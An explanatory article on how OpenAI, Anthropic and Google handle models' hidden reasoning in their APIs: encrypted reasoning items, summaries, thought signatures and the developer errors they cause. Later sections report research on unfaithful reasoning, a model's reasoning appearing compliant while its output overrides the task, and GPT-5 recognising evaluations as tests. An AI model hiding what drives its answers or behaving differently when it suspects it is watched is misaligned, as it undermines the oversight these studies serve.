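A Chat Completions response puts the model's text and any tool calls into one message. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, point out that a developer can't tell from this message whether the text or the call came first. The Responses API returns a list of items, such as messages, tool calls and reasoning, in the order the model produced them.

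When OpenAI asked o4-mini about the weather in Paris, the model returned a reasoning item, followed by a call to `get_weather` with the city's latitude and longitude. A reasoning item has an identifier that starts with `rs_` and a required `summary` list, which can be empty. The specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* also allows an `encrypted_content` field and a `content` field for readable reasoning, which a forum user links to the gpt-oss models. In the o4-mini example, the item only identifies text stored on OpenAI's servers.

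An application can get that text back to the model in three ways. The shortest is to identify the stored response in the `previous_response_id` field and send only the temperature. But the server does not carry over the developer's top-level instructions, so OpenAI's *Migrate to Responses* tells developers to resend them each time.

An application can assemble its own history by resending the items. If OpenAI has stored the response, the application can send just the reasoning item's identifier, because the server can look up the text. Only OpenAI has a copy of the reasoning, even though the developer controls the history. In OpenAI's example, the application adds the whole output to the conversation, appends the temperature and gets the answer that it is 16.3°C in Paris.

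With storage off, the server has nothing to look up. The item then has to contain the reasoning itself, in `encrypted_content`.

### The Paris question with storage switched off

OpenAI's stateless example uses o3. The first request contains the question and the description of `get_weather`. It also sets `store` to false and lists `reasoning.encrypted_content` in `include`, a field for requesting optional data. The response again contains a reasoning item and a tool call, but the reasoning item now has a string of more than a thousand unreadable characters.

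The application runs the function. (In the example, OpenAI makes up the result, 20.) The second request starts with the user's question, and these three items follow it, shortened here:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "reasoning",
    "id": "rs_6821243503d4...",
    "summary": [],
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABoISQ24OyV..."
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_...",
    "name": "get_weather",
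    "arguments": "{\"latitude\": ..., \"longitude\": ...}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_...",
    "output": "20"
  }
]
```

The application copies the first two items from the response and writes the third. The server uses the shared `call_id` to match the result to its call. The second request has to set `store` and `include` again because o3 may reason further and call another tool, in which case the application would need that reasoning too.

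OpenAI says its server decrypts the string in memory, uses it to generate the next response and then discards it, without ever writing it to disk. The server immediately encrypts any new reasoning and returns it. In the example, o3 answers that it is about 20°C in Paris.

OpenAI doesn't name its encryption method, but the string starts like a token in Fernet, a public format for authenticated encryption that puts the unencrypted creation time near the front. If the string is a Fernet token, it was created on 11 May 2025, one second after the time embedded in the item's identifier. The reasoning itself can't be read without the key.

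The encrypted string contains only the reasoning. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a developer had expected it to represent the whole conversation, so that earlier messages would not need to be resent. Another user's working code resends the question, the complete output of the first response and the new message.

Developers originally had to request the encrypted field. By November 2026, OpenAI returned it by default whenever storage was off, and described the `include` value as a legacy option that the API still accepted. An application that sends back every item it receives, in the original order, now carries the reasoning across turns even if its developer doesn't know the field exists.

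### What a zero-retention customer gains, and what it has to trust

Before May 2025, a customer with zero data retention could use a reasoning model with tools, but the model lost its reasoning at every tool call. Encrypted items then let the model keep its reasoning between calls. A bank's agent, for example, could check an account, reason about the result and make another call with its plan intact, while OpenAI kept no copy of the plan between requests. The bank can also delete the reasoning at any time by deleting the encrypted item.

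The encryption protects OpenAI by stopping the customer from reading the reasoning. OpenAI can still read it, because it holds the key and has to process the question, the tool results and the reasoning in readable form. The customer's protection is a promise OpenAI set out in August 2026 not to retain prompts or responses after it processes a request, not to let its staff review them and not to train on them unless the customer opts in. The customer cannot confirm from the encrypted string that OpenAI keeps this promise, because the string would look the same if the server had saved a copy.

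The promise also has limits, which OpenAI lists in its data controls:

- OpenAI has to approve the customer for zero data retention first.
- Prompt caching may leave encrypted data computed from the prompt on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours.
- Background mode, which lets a long request run while the application does something else, writes the response to disk for about ten minutes.
- If the model uses a tool on another company's server, that company's retention policy covers whatever the model sends it.

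OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers, with advance written notice. In one version, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Even under ordinary zero retention, automated safety checks run on each interaction as it happens.

The customer also stores text it can't inspect. If a hospital's agent reasons about a patient's record, the block probably repeats parts of that record. The hospital can encrypt the block again, restrict access to it or delete it, but it can't search it for the patient's name. This hardly matters for a single tool call, because with o3 the hospital can delete the block once the turn is over, but agents that run for days keep more blocks.

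### How much the returned reasoning helps

OpenAI says the Paris example is too simple to show much benefit, so it cites a test on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Including reasoning items improved performance by about 3% with the same prompt and setup.

OpenAI published little else about the test. It doesn't say which model it used, how many times it ran the benchmark, or whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. *Migrate to Responses* gives the same 3% as the advantage of the Responses API over Chat Completions for reasoning models "like GPT-5". The two descriptions could refer to one test, since Chat Completions drops reasoning between calls. But switching APIs can change other things too, and OpenAI attributes the 3% to the reasoning items only in the first description.

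OpenAI published more precise figures for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. They come from the retail part of Tau-Bench, where a model acts as a shop's customer service agent, using the shop's tools and following its policies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the score rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when OpenAI switched from Chat Completions to Responses and passed back earlier reasoning with `previous_response_id`. This means GPT-5 failed about a sixth fewer tasks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model no longer having to reconstruct its plan after each tool call, which is plausible for a benchmark with many calls.

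Coffey and Mital round this to 5%, if they mean the same test, and attribute the gain solely to preserved reasoning. OpenAI calls its improvements statistically significant but doesn't say how many runs it did or which statistical test it used. A cleaner experiment would have compared the Responses API with and without the preserved reasoning. OpenAI may have done this for SWE-bench, but nothing in its account of Tau-Bench suggests it did so there.

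If an application leaves out the reasoning after a tool call, the prompt stops matching the cached text at that point. In a turn with thirty tool calls, this happens thirty times.

In OpenAI's tests, cache utilization rose from 40% to 80% with the move from Chat Completions to Responses. Cached input to o4-mini cost 75% less than uncached input, so for the same amount of input, this rise would reduce the input bill from 70% of the full price to 40%. The actual saving would be smaller, because the returned reasoning adds input and caching only applies to prompts longer than 1,024 tokens.

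OpenAI has not repeated this result consistently. *Migrate to Responses* describes "40% to 80% improvement", and Coffey and Mital write that utilization was 40–80% better. If utilization started at 40%, an improvement of that size would raise it to between 56% and 72%, well short of the doubling originally claimed. Prashant Mital, OpenAI's head of applied AI, later wrote on X that rates had jumped "from 40-80% on some workloads", which is closer to the original claim but limited to certain workloads. OpenAI describes none of these workloads, so developers can't tell whether their own applications resemble them.

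None of these tests measured the encrypted route separately. The model should do equally well with it, because it gets the same reasoning whether the server looks the text up or decrypts it. Sending the blocks back and forth could take longer, though. The tests also provide little evidence about keeping reasoning after a turn ends. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* says that the Responses API lets the model keep its reasoning "across turns and tool calls", and Coffey and Mital write that it survives into the next turn. But OpenAI later said that models released before GPT-5.6 did not use reasoning from earlier turns by default. Either the claims about GPT-5 were too broad or "turn" meant a single request.

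Still, a gain of a few percent within a turn is reason enough to return the reasoning, especially if doing so also makes the input cheaper. The gain is weaker support for Mital's statement that developers who stay on Chat Completions are missing out on performance, because how much they miss depends on how often their application calls tools.

### "Not found"

Developers almost immediately had trouble using the API with storage off. A developer in the forum thread *Requests API does not support manual context management?* had read in OpenAI's reference that applications managing their own history should send reasoning items back to the API. When they sent back an item from o3, the API returned an error saying it could not find the item because "items are not persisted when store is set to false".

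In the request printed in the thread, the reasoning item had an identifier and a summary but no encrypted content, so the server looked for a stored copy that didn't exist. The error message suggested turning storage on or removing the item. Zero-retention customers can't turn storage on, and removing the item discards the reasoning. Requesting encrypted content would have worked, but the message didn't mention it. The developer instead used what they called "an ugly hack", reformatting the summary as an ordinary assistant message.

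Developers who requested the encrypted content then had to work out where to put it. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a developer first tried it as a request setting, which the API rejected. They then tried returning `rsp.reasoning`, which caused no error, but the model seemed to have no context. A message with the role "reasoning" was also rejected. The second attempt had returned only the reasoning settings, such as the level of effort, because `rsp.reasoning` holds those settings and the reasoning itself is in the response's list of output items.

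Other errors came from separating items that belong together. In *Responses API: invalid_request_error*, a developer's application resent tool calls and their results but not the reasoning. This worked with o3-mini, but o4-mini rejected every such request because a tool call had arrived "without its required 'reasoning' item". In *400 Item 'rs_xxx' of type 'reasoning' was provided without its required following item*, the API also rejected a reasoning item with nothing after it. Someone replied that this was "kind of unusual" and recommended contacting OpenAI's support team. An application that trims old messages to save space can easily cause either error by cutting between the two items.

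Encrypted reasoning also doesn't make every other kind of item usable without storage. In *Code Interpreter tool with store=False*, a developer used the tool that lets a model run code on OpenAI's servers. They sent back the complete item, including the code and its output, but still got the "not found" error and asked whether the item had some hidden state.

The problem continued into 2026. In March, the thread *`store: false` breaks multi-turn computer-use* described an application that let the model operate a computer through screenshots. Sending the output back to the API unchanged produced a "not found" error, and removing the reasoning item, as the error message advised, produced an internal server error. The developer wrote that the item had no useful content, so it probably lacked the encrypted field. They wanted the API to accept its own output as input, or the documentation to explain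 what to change.

Returning the field by default should prevent the most common version of this error, because developers no longer need to know about `include`. It can't help applications that keep only the fields they recognise or drop reasoning items on purpose. OpenAI now also explicitly tells developers in its guide to keep all the output items in order. It is unclear whether the code interpreter and computer-use errors still occur.

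### No encrypted copy of a stored response

In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer tried to download an encrypted copy of the reasoning in a response that OpenAI had stored. The API rejected the request with the error "encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses". The developer had to use storage because they were making background requests with flex processing, a cheaper and slower service, and those requests did not support stateless use.

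OpenAI's refusal to return encrypted reasoning when storage is on has no obvious security purpose, since it gives the same encrypted reasoning to anyone who turns storage off. Perhaps OpenAI saw no need to return a copy while it was storing one. But the developer wanted a copy because the stored one belongs to one project and expires.

As of November 2026, OpenAI still promised the encrypted field only for responses created in stateless mode. The particular case may have become easier, though, because OpenAI's data controls now describe background requests with storage off for some customers, where the response is deleted after the short polling period, and OpenAI is winding down flex processing. Developers still have no documented way to keep the reasoning when they move a conversation they have already stored.

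### Why not Chat Completions?

Many applications already used Chat Completions and kept their own history, so encrypted reasoning looked like a natural addition to that API. In *`reasoning.encrypted_content` support for Chat Completions API?*, a developer called its absence "a huge headache" and argued that a request with encrypted reasoning is stateless anyway, which removes the main reason to use the Responses API.

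Another user replied that the older format had no place for separate items, and that adding one would break existing code. The first developer answered that the field could be optional, so code that didn't request it wouldn't receive it, and that OpenAI had added new message roles before. The first developer's argument seems better, because DeepSeek had added readable reasoning to the Chat Completions format with one extra field, and an encrypted string would fit in one too. Preserving the order of several pieces of reasoning, text and tool calls in one message would be harder, but an application making one call at a time would rarely need that order.

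Goedecke, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*, attributes the new interface to OpenAI's secrecy. Coffey and Mital partly agree. They write that OpenAI doesn't expose the raw chain of thought because it may contain hallucinations and harmful content, and because exposing it "opens up competitive risks" for the company. Secrecy explains why the reasoning has to be encrypted, but not why only one of OpenAI's two interfaces can carry it, since an encrypted string would be just as unreadable in a Chat Completions message. A better explanation for that restriction is that OpenAI wants to move developers to the newer interface. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* calls the Responses API "the path forward for new reasoning capabilities" and warns startups against being left on legacy APIs.

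OpenAI's most direct reply to the complaints was Mital's thread on X, reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI leader admits way too much confusion about Responses API posts thread*. Mital conceded that the confusion was "partly on us" because OpenAI had not always been clear about why it built the API or how to use it. The most common misunderstanding was that Responses required storage. Mital correctly replied that developers could ask for encrypted items and keep the state themselves.

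Responses lacks the Chat Completions setting `n`, which returns several alternative answers to one request, so Mital's further claim that Responses is a superset of the older API isn't quite true. *Migrate to Responses* confirms the omission, which means a developer who wants five answers has to send five requests.

In September 2025, Coffey and Mital told developers that Chat Completions "isn't going away" and that they could keep using it if it worked for them. The interface still exists, but OpenAI has narrowed what it can do. Starting with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, Chat Completions supports tool calls only if the developer sets the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra don't accept `none`, so they can't call tools through Chat Completions. An agent built on Chat Completions has to stay with older models or move to Responses.

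## Summaries replace readable reasoning (May 2025 to 2026)

Over three days in May 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all changed the reasoning their models returned to developers. On 20 May, Google replaced Gemini's readable reasoning with summaries. OpenAI announced its encrypted reasoning items the next day, and on 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which also return summaries. Until that week, people could read Claude's raw chain of thought through the API and Gemini's in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to show its full reasoning, but Anthropic's later models did not.

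### A second model writes Claude's summaries

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given trust as its first reason for showing Claude's reasoning. It explained the reversal only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes a company statement that the update was meant to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". Anthropic's documentation adds that summaries prevent misuse, but doesn't specify what kind. This could include copying by competitors or jailbreaking, which Anthropic had already found easier when people could see the reasoning.

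Claude 4 still writes its full reasoning first. A different, smaller model then summarizes it, and the API can stream the summary to the developer with little delay. The summary goes in the thinking block's `thinking` field, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the reasoning itself. The `signature` field, which with Claude 3.7 Sonnet only had to prove where the readable text came from, now holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic warned developers that signatures would be much longer than before.

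When the application returns the block, Claude gets its original reasoning back from the signature and never receives the summary. A mistake in the summary therefore can't mislead Claude at the next step, and a developer can't correct Claude by rewriting the summary.

Anthropic charges for the full reasoning and nothing for the summary. If Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 10,000 reasoning tokens and the smaller model summarized them in 2,000, the customer would pay for the 10,000, or 15 cents at Sonnet 4's price of $15 per million output tokens. The thinking budget also applies to the full reasoning.

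At launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* said that only about 5% of reasoning needed condensing and that most of it was short enough to display in full. But the documentation for the same models said that the API returned a summary of the reasoning, with more detail in the first few lines to help developers improve their prompts. Anthropic now says that the displayed text is never the raw chain of thought, and Claude Mythos Preview does not provide the detailed opening lines.

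Customers who needed the raw text for advanced prompt engineering could ask Anthropic's sales team about a "Developer Mode". This resembled the option OpenAI had passed over with o1, showing the reasoning to developers under certain conditions. Anthropic's arrangement probably suited large customers better than developers who needed to fix a bug quickly.

### OpenAI asks for identification first

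OpenAI's API for o1 gave developers no account of the model's reasoning. In 2025, developers using o3 and o4-mini could request a summary, but OpenAI first required many of them to verify their identity. In the forum post *The new “verify your ID” now required on these models for*, a developer listed reasoning summaries and streaming o3's output among the features that required verification.

The check also applied to GPT-5. In *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?*, a developer who requested a summary without being verified got a 400 error with instructions to verify the organisation and wait up to 15 minutes. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for an original government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and one person can verify only one organisation. In *Reasoning no longer available in API responses?*, a developer described the documents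 OpenAI collects for verification as "personal information waiting for security breach".

OpenAI says the check is there "to ensure safe deployment", but a summary of how GPT-5 reached an answer seems no more dangerous than the answer. The check makes more sense as a way to identify customers who collect summaries in bulk to train another model, though OpenAI does not give that reason in its instructions for summaries.

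As with Claude, the summary seems to be for people only. In the forum thread *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a developer with a zero-retention application asked whether they could return the encrypted reasoning and leave the summary empty to save tokens. Another user replied that the model receives the encrypted reasoning and not the summary, so emptying the summary saves no tokens.

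Even verified developers often got no summary. In the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer reported twelve empty summaries in a single o3 response. Another usually got summaries before text answers but often got none directly before a tool call, and suspected that the reasoning there was too short to summarise.

A reply on OpenAI's behalf called the omissions "known and expected", particularly when a request includes tools. It recommended leaving out the `tools` setting, which an agent cannot do. OpenAI had improved summaries for the GPT-5 models, but a later reply about GPT-5.2 still described occasional empty summaries as expected. In spring 2026, OpenAI's short `concise` summaries began coming back empty. According to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a forum member reproduced the fault on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4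 and GPT-5.4 mini and reported it to OpenAI.

### Gemini users protest

Google's change drew the loudest protest, because people had grown used to working with Gemini 2.5 Pro's readable reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called the summaries "a fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation. The post received 107 likes.

A Google employee replied that the company was keen to understand people's uses for the raw text. Users found it galling to be asked after the removal, but they answered in detail:

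- One had relied on the reasoning to confirm that Gemini followed a set of custom instructions every time, and cancelled a subscription when it disappeared.
- Another could tell from a single paragraph of reasoning that Gemini had misread a request, and would then fix the wording and try again.
- A third used it to get past flattery. Gemini's reasoning pointed out flaws in the user's work that its polite answer left out.
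- Someone writing in Chinese reported that even the summary often failed to appear.

Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identifies as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest reply. In *Massive Regression*, he wrote that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and that Google could explore restoring them in AI Studio. He pointed out that the API had not returned raw reasoning for some months, so developers using it were gaining summaries without losing anything. He thought summaries were the better product for the Gemini app, where very few people read the reasoning.

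Kilpatrick also called the summary "purely cosmetic", since Gemini still reasons in full and the summary comes afterwards. This addresses the concern that Gemini had become less capable, but doesn't help users who can no longer see why an answer went wrong. In another reply in *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions.

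None of these replies explained why Google had to remove the raw text from AI Studio, a tool for developers. A product manager for the Gemini API wrote in *Massive Regression* that teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons, promised early notice of future changes, and asked for help improving the summaries. One user guessed that Google wanted to stop competitors from training on the reasoning. Kilpatrick expected that raw thoughts might eventually become a "critical requirement" for all AI systems as models do more work between answers. Eighteen months later, Google's API still returned only summaries.

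### What the APIs show in late 2026

Anthropic has gone further and now hides even the summary by default on its newer models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers choose what they receive with a setting called `display`:

| `display` | Reasoning | Progress notes between tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | Summary | Summary, in the same kind of block |
| `omitted` | Empty | Empty |
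| `updates` (beta) | Empty | Summary |

Under `omitted`, the application still receives a thinking block with its encrypted signature and has to return it as usual. These blocks are different from redacted ones. Anthropic says omitting summaries lets the answer start sooner, because the server doesn't stream a summary first. Omitting them doesn't change the price. A developer can turn summaries back on with one setting, so the default matters mostly to people who discover after a failure that their logs contain only empty blocks.

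The progress notes are a newer feature, available on models including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude writes them for the person watching, not as part of its reasoning. In Anthropic's example, an agent is investigating a login test that fails after an hour. Before editing a file, it reports that the code never refreshes the expired token when it retries, and that it is about to add the missing call. The developer sees a summary of each note but pays for the full text.

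Notes like this make good status lines and may be all an end user wants, but they are an incomplete record for debugging. Claude can skip any note, and it writes fewer at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is also when developers have the most steps to check.

Asking Claude to put its reasoning in the answer instead may now fail. On several models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, a request that tries to draw out internal reasoning can end in a refusal with the category `reasoning_extraction`. The API reports this as a successful request with the stop reason `refusal`, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. For most refusals, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* suggests trying another Claude model, but for this category it tells developers to change the prompt.

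Ordinary prompts can run into this rule. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026) advises developers who move to that model to search their old prompts for phrases such as "show your thinking". People wrote many of those phrases to get better answers from models that did not reason on their own. Anthropic directs developers to the thinking blocks instead, but those contain a summary at most. Refusing a single request is milder than OpenAI's response to the same kind of probing in 2024, when it sent users emails threatening to cut off their access to its reasoning models.

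OpenAI includes a summary only when a developer asks for one, and may still require verification. The developer can choose `concise`, `detailed`, or `auto`, which gives the most detailed kind the model supports. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Claude's progress notes is a message the model writes before a tool call. OpenAI labels this message `commentary` to distinguish it from the `final_answer`. If an application loses these labels when it resends the history, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may treat a progress message as a finished answer.

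Google's summaries are also off by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every block of reasoning in the newer Interactions API has an encrypted signature, but the summary may be empty if Gemini reasoned only a little or the reasoning consisted of images. Google recommends reading the summaries to understand failures and improve prompts, although it admitted in 2025 that they lacked the depth for this. It has published no measurements of how much they have improved since then.

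### A wrong tool call, an ignored instruction and a runaway bill

How much developers lose depends on what they are trying to find out. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change a delivery address and the agent cancels the order. If the agent misunderstood the customer, the developer needs to fix the prompt. If it misread the description of the cancellation tool, the developer needs to fix that description. If it concluded from an earlier result that the address could no longer be changed, and decided to cancel and reorder, the developer needs to fix its permissions.

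The raw chain of thought would often settle this in a sentence, and a summary might too if it mentions the decision. A progress note such as "Cancelling the order so it can be placed again" would rule out two of the explanations. But the developer has to receive a summary or note for that step, and OpenAI's summaries have been least reliable just before tool calls.

Summaries make it harder to trace why a model ignored an instruction. If a prompt contains thirty rules and the agent breaks the seventeenth, the raw reasoning may include a line that misreads that rule, but a summary of the whole task will probably omit it. A mention of the rule in the summary could help the developer find the mistake, but if there is none, Claude may have overlooked the rule or the summarising model may have left it out. The Gemini user who wanted to see each instruction followed had a legitimate need that a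 summary does not meet.

Summaries are more useful for explaining an unexpectedly high bill. OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens separately, so a developer can easily find the expensive requests. In one of Google's examples, a puzzle about who lives in which house takes 297 reasoning tokens and 171 tokens of visible output. If the reasoning count suddenly rose to 60,000, a summary could show that the model had tried the same repair repeatedly. The developer could then add a stopping rule without reading every attempt in full. But a summary can't confirm the token count, which was another complaint in Ji_LingXuan's thread.

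Summaries also work well for showing end users what an application is doing. One of the developers who complained about o3's empty summaries wanted them for a product because its more sceptical customers liked to see sources and steps. Those customers need an outline they can follow, and raw reasoning would probably discourage them.

### How much a summary leaves out

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but it has not published a test of this. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) judged the reasoning more detailed than the summaries developers receive.

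That comparison is qualitative. The researchers also had no official copy of the reasoning, so they could not guarantee that the text they compared with the summaries was exact.

Reasoning contains a lot of repeated arithmetic and abandoned attempts, and a summary could cut most of it and keep every decision. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that a teacher may solve a problem with many false starts and then explain it without them. Students benefit from that, but a developer is often looking for a false start, such as a mistaken assumption, and a summary could cut it.

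Some omissions may also be deliberate. OpenAI trained o1's summarising model to avoid content that its policies disallow, so a summary could omit reasoning for policy reasons even if it mattered to the answer. A fair test would be to plant known errors in a model's reasoning and count how many appear in the summary. Providers could run that test on their own models without releasing any raw text.

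### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Restoring the full text would only partly solve the problem, because the reasoning itself may leave out what produced the answer. In Anthropic's tests with planted clues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the clue that had changed its answer. In the follow-up study later in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

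A summary can also omit the acknowledgement when the reasoning includes it. If summaries kept four out of five of those mentions, a reader would see Claude acknowledge the clue in 20% of cases instead of 25%. The four-out-of-five figure is made up, since nobody has published the real one, but on this kind of question most of the loss would occur before the reasoning was summarised.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) looks for a more troubling pattern, in which the reasoning complies with a task but the output doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each reasoned step by step and then wrote a summary in 940 cases under two conditions, producing 5,640 pieces of reasoning. Another model sorted these by content, separating cases where the model openly decides to override its task from cases where the reasoning looks obedient but the output isn't. Full access to the reasoning would expose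 the first kind but not the second. The labels are only as reliable as the judgement of the single model that assigned them.

In a paper with colleagues, Kambhampati goes further and argues that reasoning tokens can look like human working without serving the same purpose. They cite experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. Training often rewards only the final result, so the text before it need not be a good explanation. Kambhampati also doubts that most users could make sense of the raw text, and says that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" about a simple planning problem.

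These findings weaken the claim that developers could see why a model acted if only providers showed them the text, but they don't make the text useless. A model can use a clue to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it would have more trouble planning a forty-step repair that way, so its reasoning about the repair is probably more informative. Developers also usually need an idea of what to change rather than proof that a sentence caused a mistake, and they can test the idea by making the change and running the request again several times. The Gemini users who spotted a misreading, reworded the prompt and got a better answer were doing this. Without the reasoning, developers can still test changes, but they have to try more guesses and pay for each one.

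### Who outside the companies has read it

A few outside evaluators have read reasoning that ordinary developers cannot see. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, read GPT-5's reasoning as part of an evaluation before the model's release in August 2025. METR found passages in which GPT-5 recognised its task as a test, and the model occasionally named METR. A summary could easily have left out such a remark, though it matters for judging whether the model behaves the same way outside tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also read o3's raw reasoning for a joint study with OpenAI and published excerpts in September 2025.

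OpenAI chose both evaluators, and their access depended on its agreement. This arrangement can reveal safety problems, and it shows that a provider can share raw reasoning with selected outsiders while hiding it from the public. It doesn't help a developer whose agent has cancelled the wrong order. Independent researchers also can't check a claim such as Anthropic's about key ideas, because they would need an authentic copy of the reasoning to compare with each summary.

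## Gemini 3 makes returning the signature compulsory, and client software breaks (November 2025 to February 2026)

Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. An application that lost the model's reasoning partway through a turn got worse answers with Gemini 2.5, but gets an error with Gemini 3. Software that had been dropping Gemini's thought signatures unnoticed now failed as soon as the model called a tool.

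### From a warning to an error

Google calls a thought signature a "save state", from which Gemini resumes its reasoning after a tool call. In `generateContent`, Google's original interface for Gemini, the reasoning has no block of its own, so Google attaches the signature to another part of the response, such as a tool call or text. Gemini 2.5 puts it on the first part of any response that includes a tool call, and returning it is optional. If a Gemini 3 response includes a tool call, the signature is always on the first one. Otherwise, it is on the last part of the response, but only if the model did some reasoning.

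Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced the new rules in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, a week after the launch. A missing signature causes a 400 error during tool use and when generating or editing images. It causes no error in ordinary text conversations, but they warn that it will make Gemini's reasoning and answers worse. They don't say by how much, whereas OpenAI had published some figures for its own models.

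The rule applies even when developers set Gemini's thinking level to `minimal`, and hiding the readable summaries doesn't remove the signatures.

### How the API checks a request

Google describes the check for tool calls in enough detail to follow it by hand:

1. The API searches the conversation from newest to oldest for the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text. Tool results don't count, although they also have the role `user`.
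2. It treats every tool call after that message as part of the current turn.
3. It looks for a signature on the first tool call in each step of that turn.
4. If a signature is missing, it rejects the whole request with an error that identifies the tool call and its position.

In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini first calls the flight tool:

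```json
{
  "role": "model",
  "parts": [
    {
      "functionCall": {
        "name": "check_flight",
        "args": {"flight": "AA100"}
      },
      "thoughtSignature": "<Signature A>"
    }
  ]
}
```

The whole turn takes three requests:

| Request | Signatures it must include | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | None | `check_flight`, with signature A |
| Adds that call and its result (delayed, leaving at 12 PM) | A | `book_taxi` for 10 AM, with signature B |
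| Adds that call and its result (booked) | A and B | A text answer |

The third request has to include signature A again, although the API already accepted it in the second. An application that kept only the newest signature would pass the check on the second request and fail it on the third. By then it would have booked the taxi, but the user would see an error, and if the application restarted the task, it might book a second taxi.

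If the user then asks about the flight home, a new turn begins. The API's search stops at the new question, so it no longer checks for A or B.

### Two tool calls at once

Gemini can also call several tools in one response. When a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, Gemini returns two calls to `get_current_temperature`, and only the Paris call has a signature. Both calls belong to one step, so the API requires only that signature.

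The application has to leave the signature on the Paris call and send both calls back, followed by both results (15°C and 12°C). If it puts the Paris result between the two calls, the API returns a 400 error.

Google's own sample code doesn't follow Google's instruction to return everything exactly as received. Gemini's calls put the city in an argument called `location`, but the sample sends them back with that argument renamed `city`.

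In *Gemini 3.0 Flash Error*, a user of the voice-agent platform Retell AI reported that single function calls worked but parallel ones failed because of a missing signature. One possible cause is that the platform split the response into a separate message for each call. The second call would then look like a new step without a signature.

### Tool calls that Gemini did not make

Some tool calls never had a signature. An application can run a function without a request from Gemini and then add the call and its result to the conversation, or the call can come from another company's model. For these cases, Google publishes two dummy signatures that switch off the check: `skip_thought_signature_validator` and `context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go`. Google describes the first as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

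The check is useful for catching software that has lost a signature by accident, but it can't be meant to prove that Gemini made a tool call, because anyone can copy the dummy strings from Google's website. A developer can use one to attribute a tool call to Gemini that it never made, but not to invent the reasoning behind the call.

A developer who moves a conversation from Claude to Gemini can transfer the messages, tool calls and results, but not Claude's reasoning. The transferred history might include a query to a sales database but not the reasoning about how to use the figures. Switching between turns is easier because the Gemini API doesn't check tool calls from earlier turns for signatures. To switch during a turn, the developer has to put a dummy signature on the first tool call of every step so far in that turn.

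extrastu, a user of an application called Alma, reported what happens otherwise. After they switched from Claude to Gemini, the API rejected a `TodoWrite` call at position 258 for lack of a signature. The unfinished task would not close, and the conversation could not continue.

Vybestack's (2025) code for a coding tool adds the first dummy string to any tool call in the current turn that has no signature. This keeps the tool working after a switch, but if a bug deletes one of Gemini's real signatures, the developer gets worse answers instead of an error, as with Gemini 2.5.

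### Frameworks that dropped the signature

Google's official libraries return signatures automatically if the application uses their standard chat history. But many developers use frameworks or gateways that work with several companies' models and convert each response to a common format. If the format has no place for a signature, the developer never receives one to send back.

*Unlock Gemini 3.0 Pro with thought signature support* (2025) announced the necessary update to Agno, one such framework, three days after Gemini 3's release.

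Discourse's plugin had already broken with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in *Google gemini-3-api helper API response error*, a user reported that Discourse's AI helper failed on a search call with Gemini 3. One of the developers called Google's scheme "a surprisingly complicated protocol", especially with several tool calls. Discourse's software could already store provider-specific data with a piece of reasoning, but not with a tool call, which is where Google puts the signature. The developers fixed this by storing the data with tool calls too.

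Helix's *adding support for gemini thought signatures* describes a similar fault in a platform that uses OpenAI's Chat Completions format internally. The format has no field for a signature on a tool call, so Helix lost the signatures when it converted Gemini's responses. It now stores them in a separate cache and reattaches them before sending the conversation back to Google. The original bug report was about Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Helix says that missing signatures shouldn't cause errors with Gemini 2.5.

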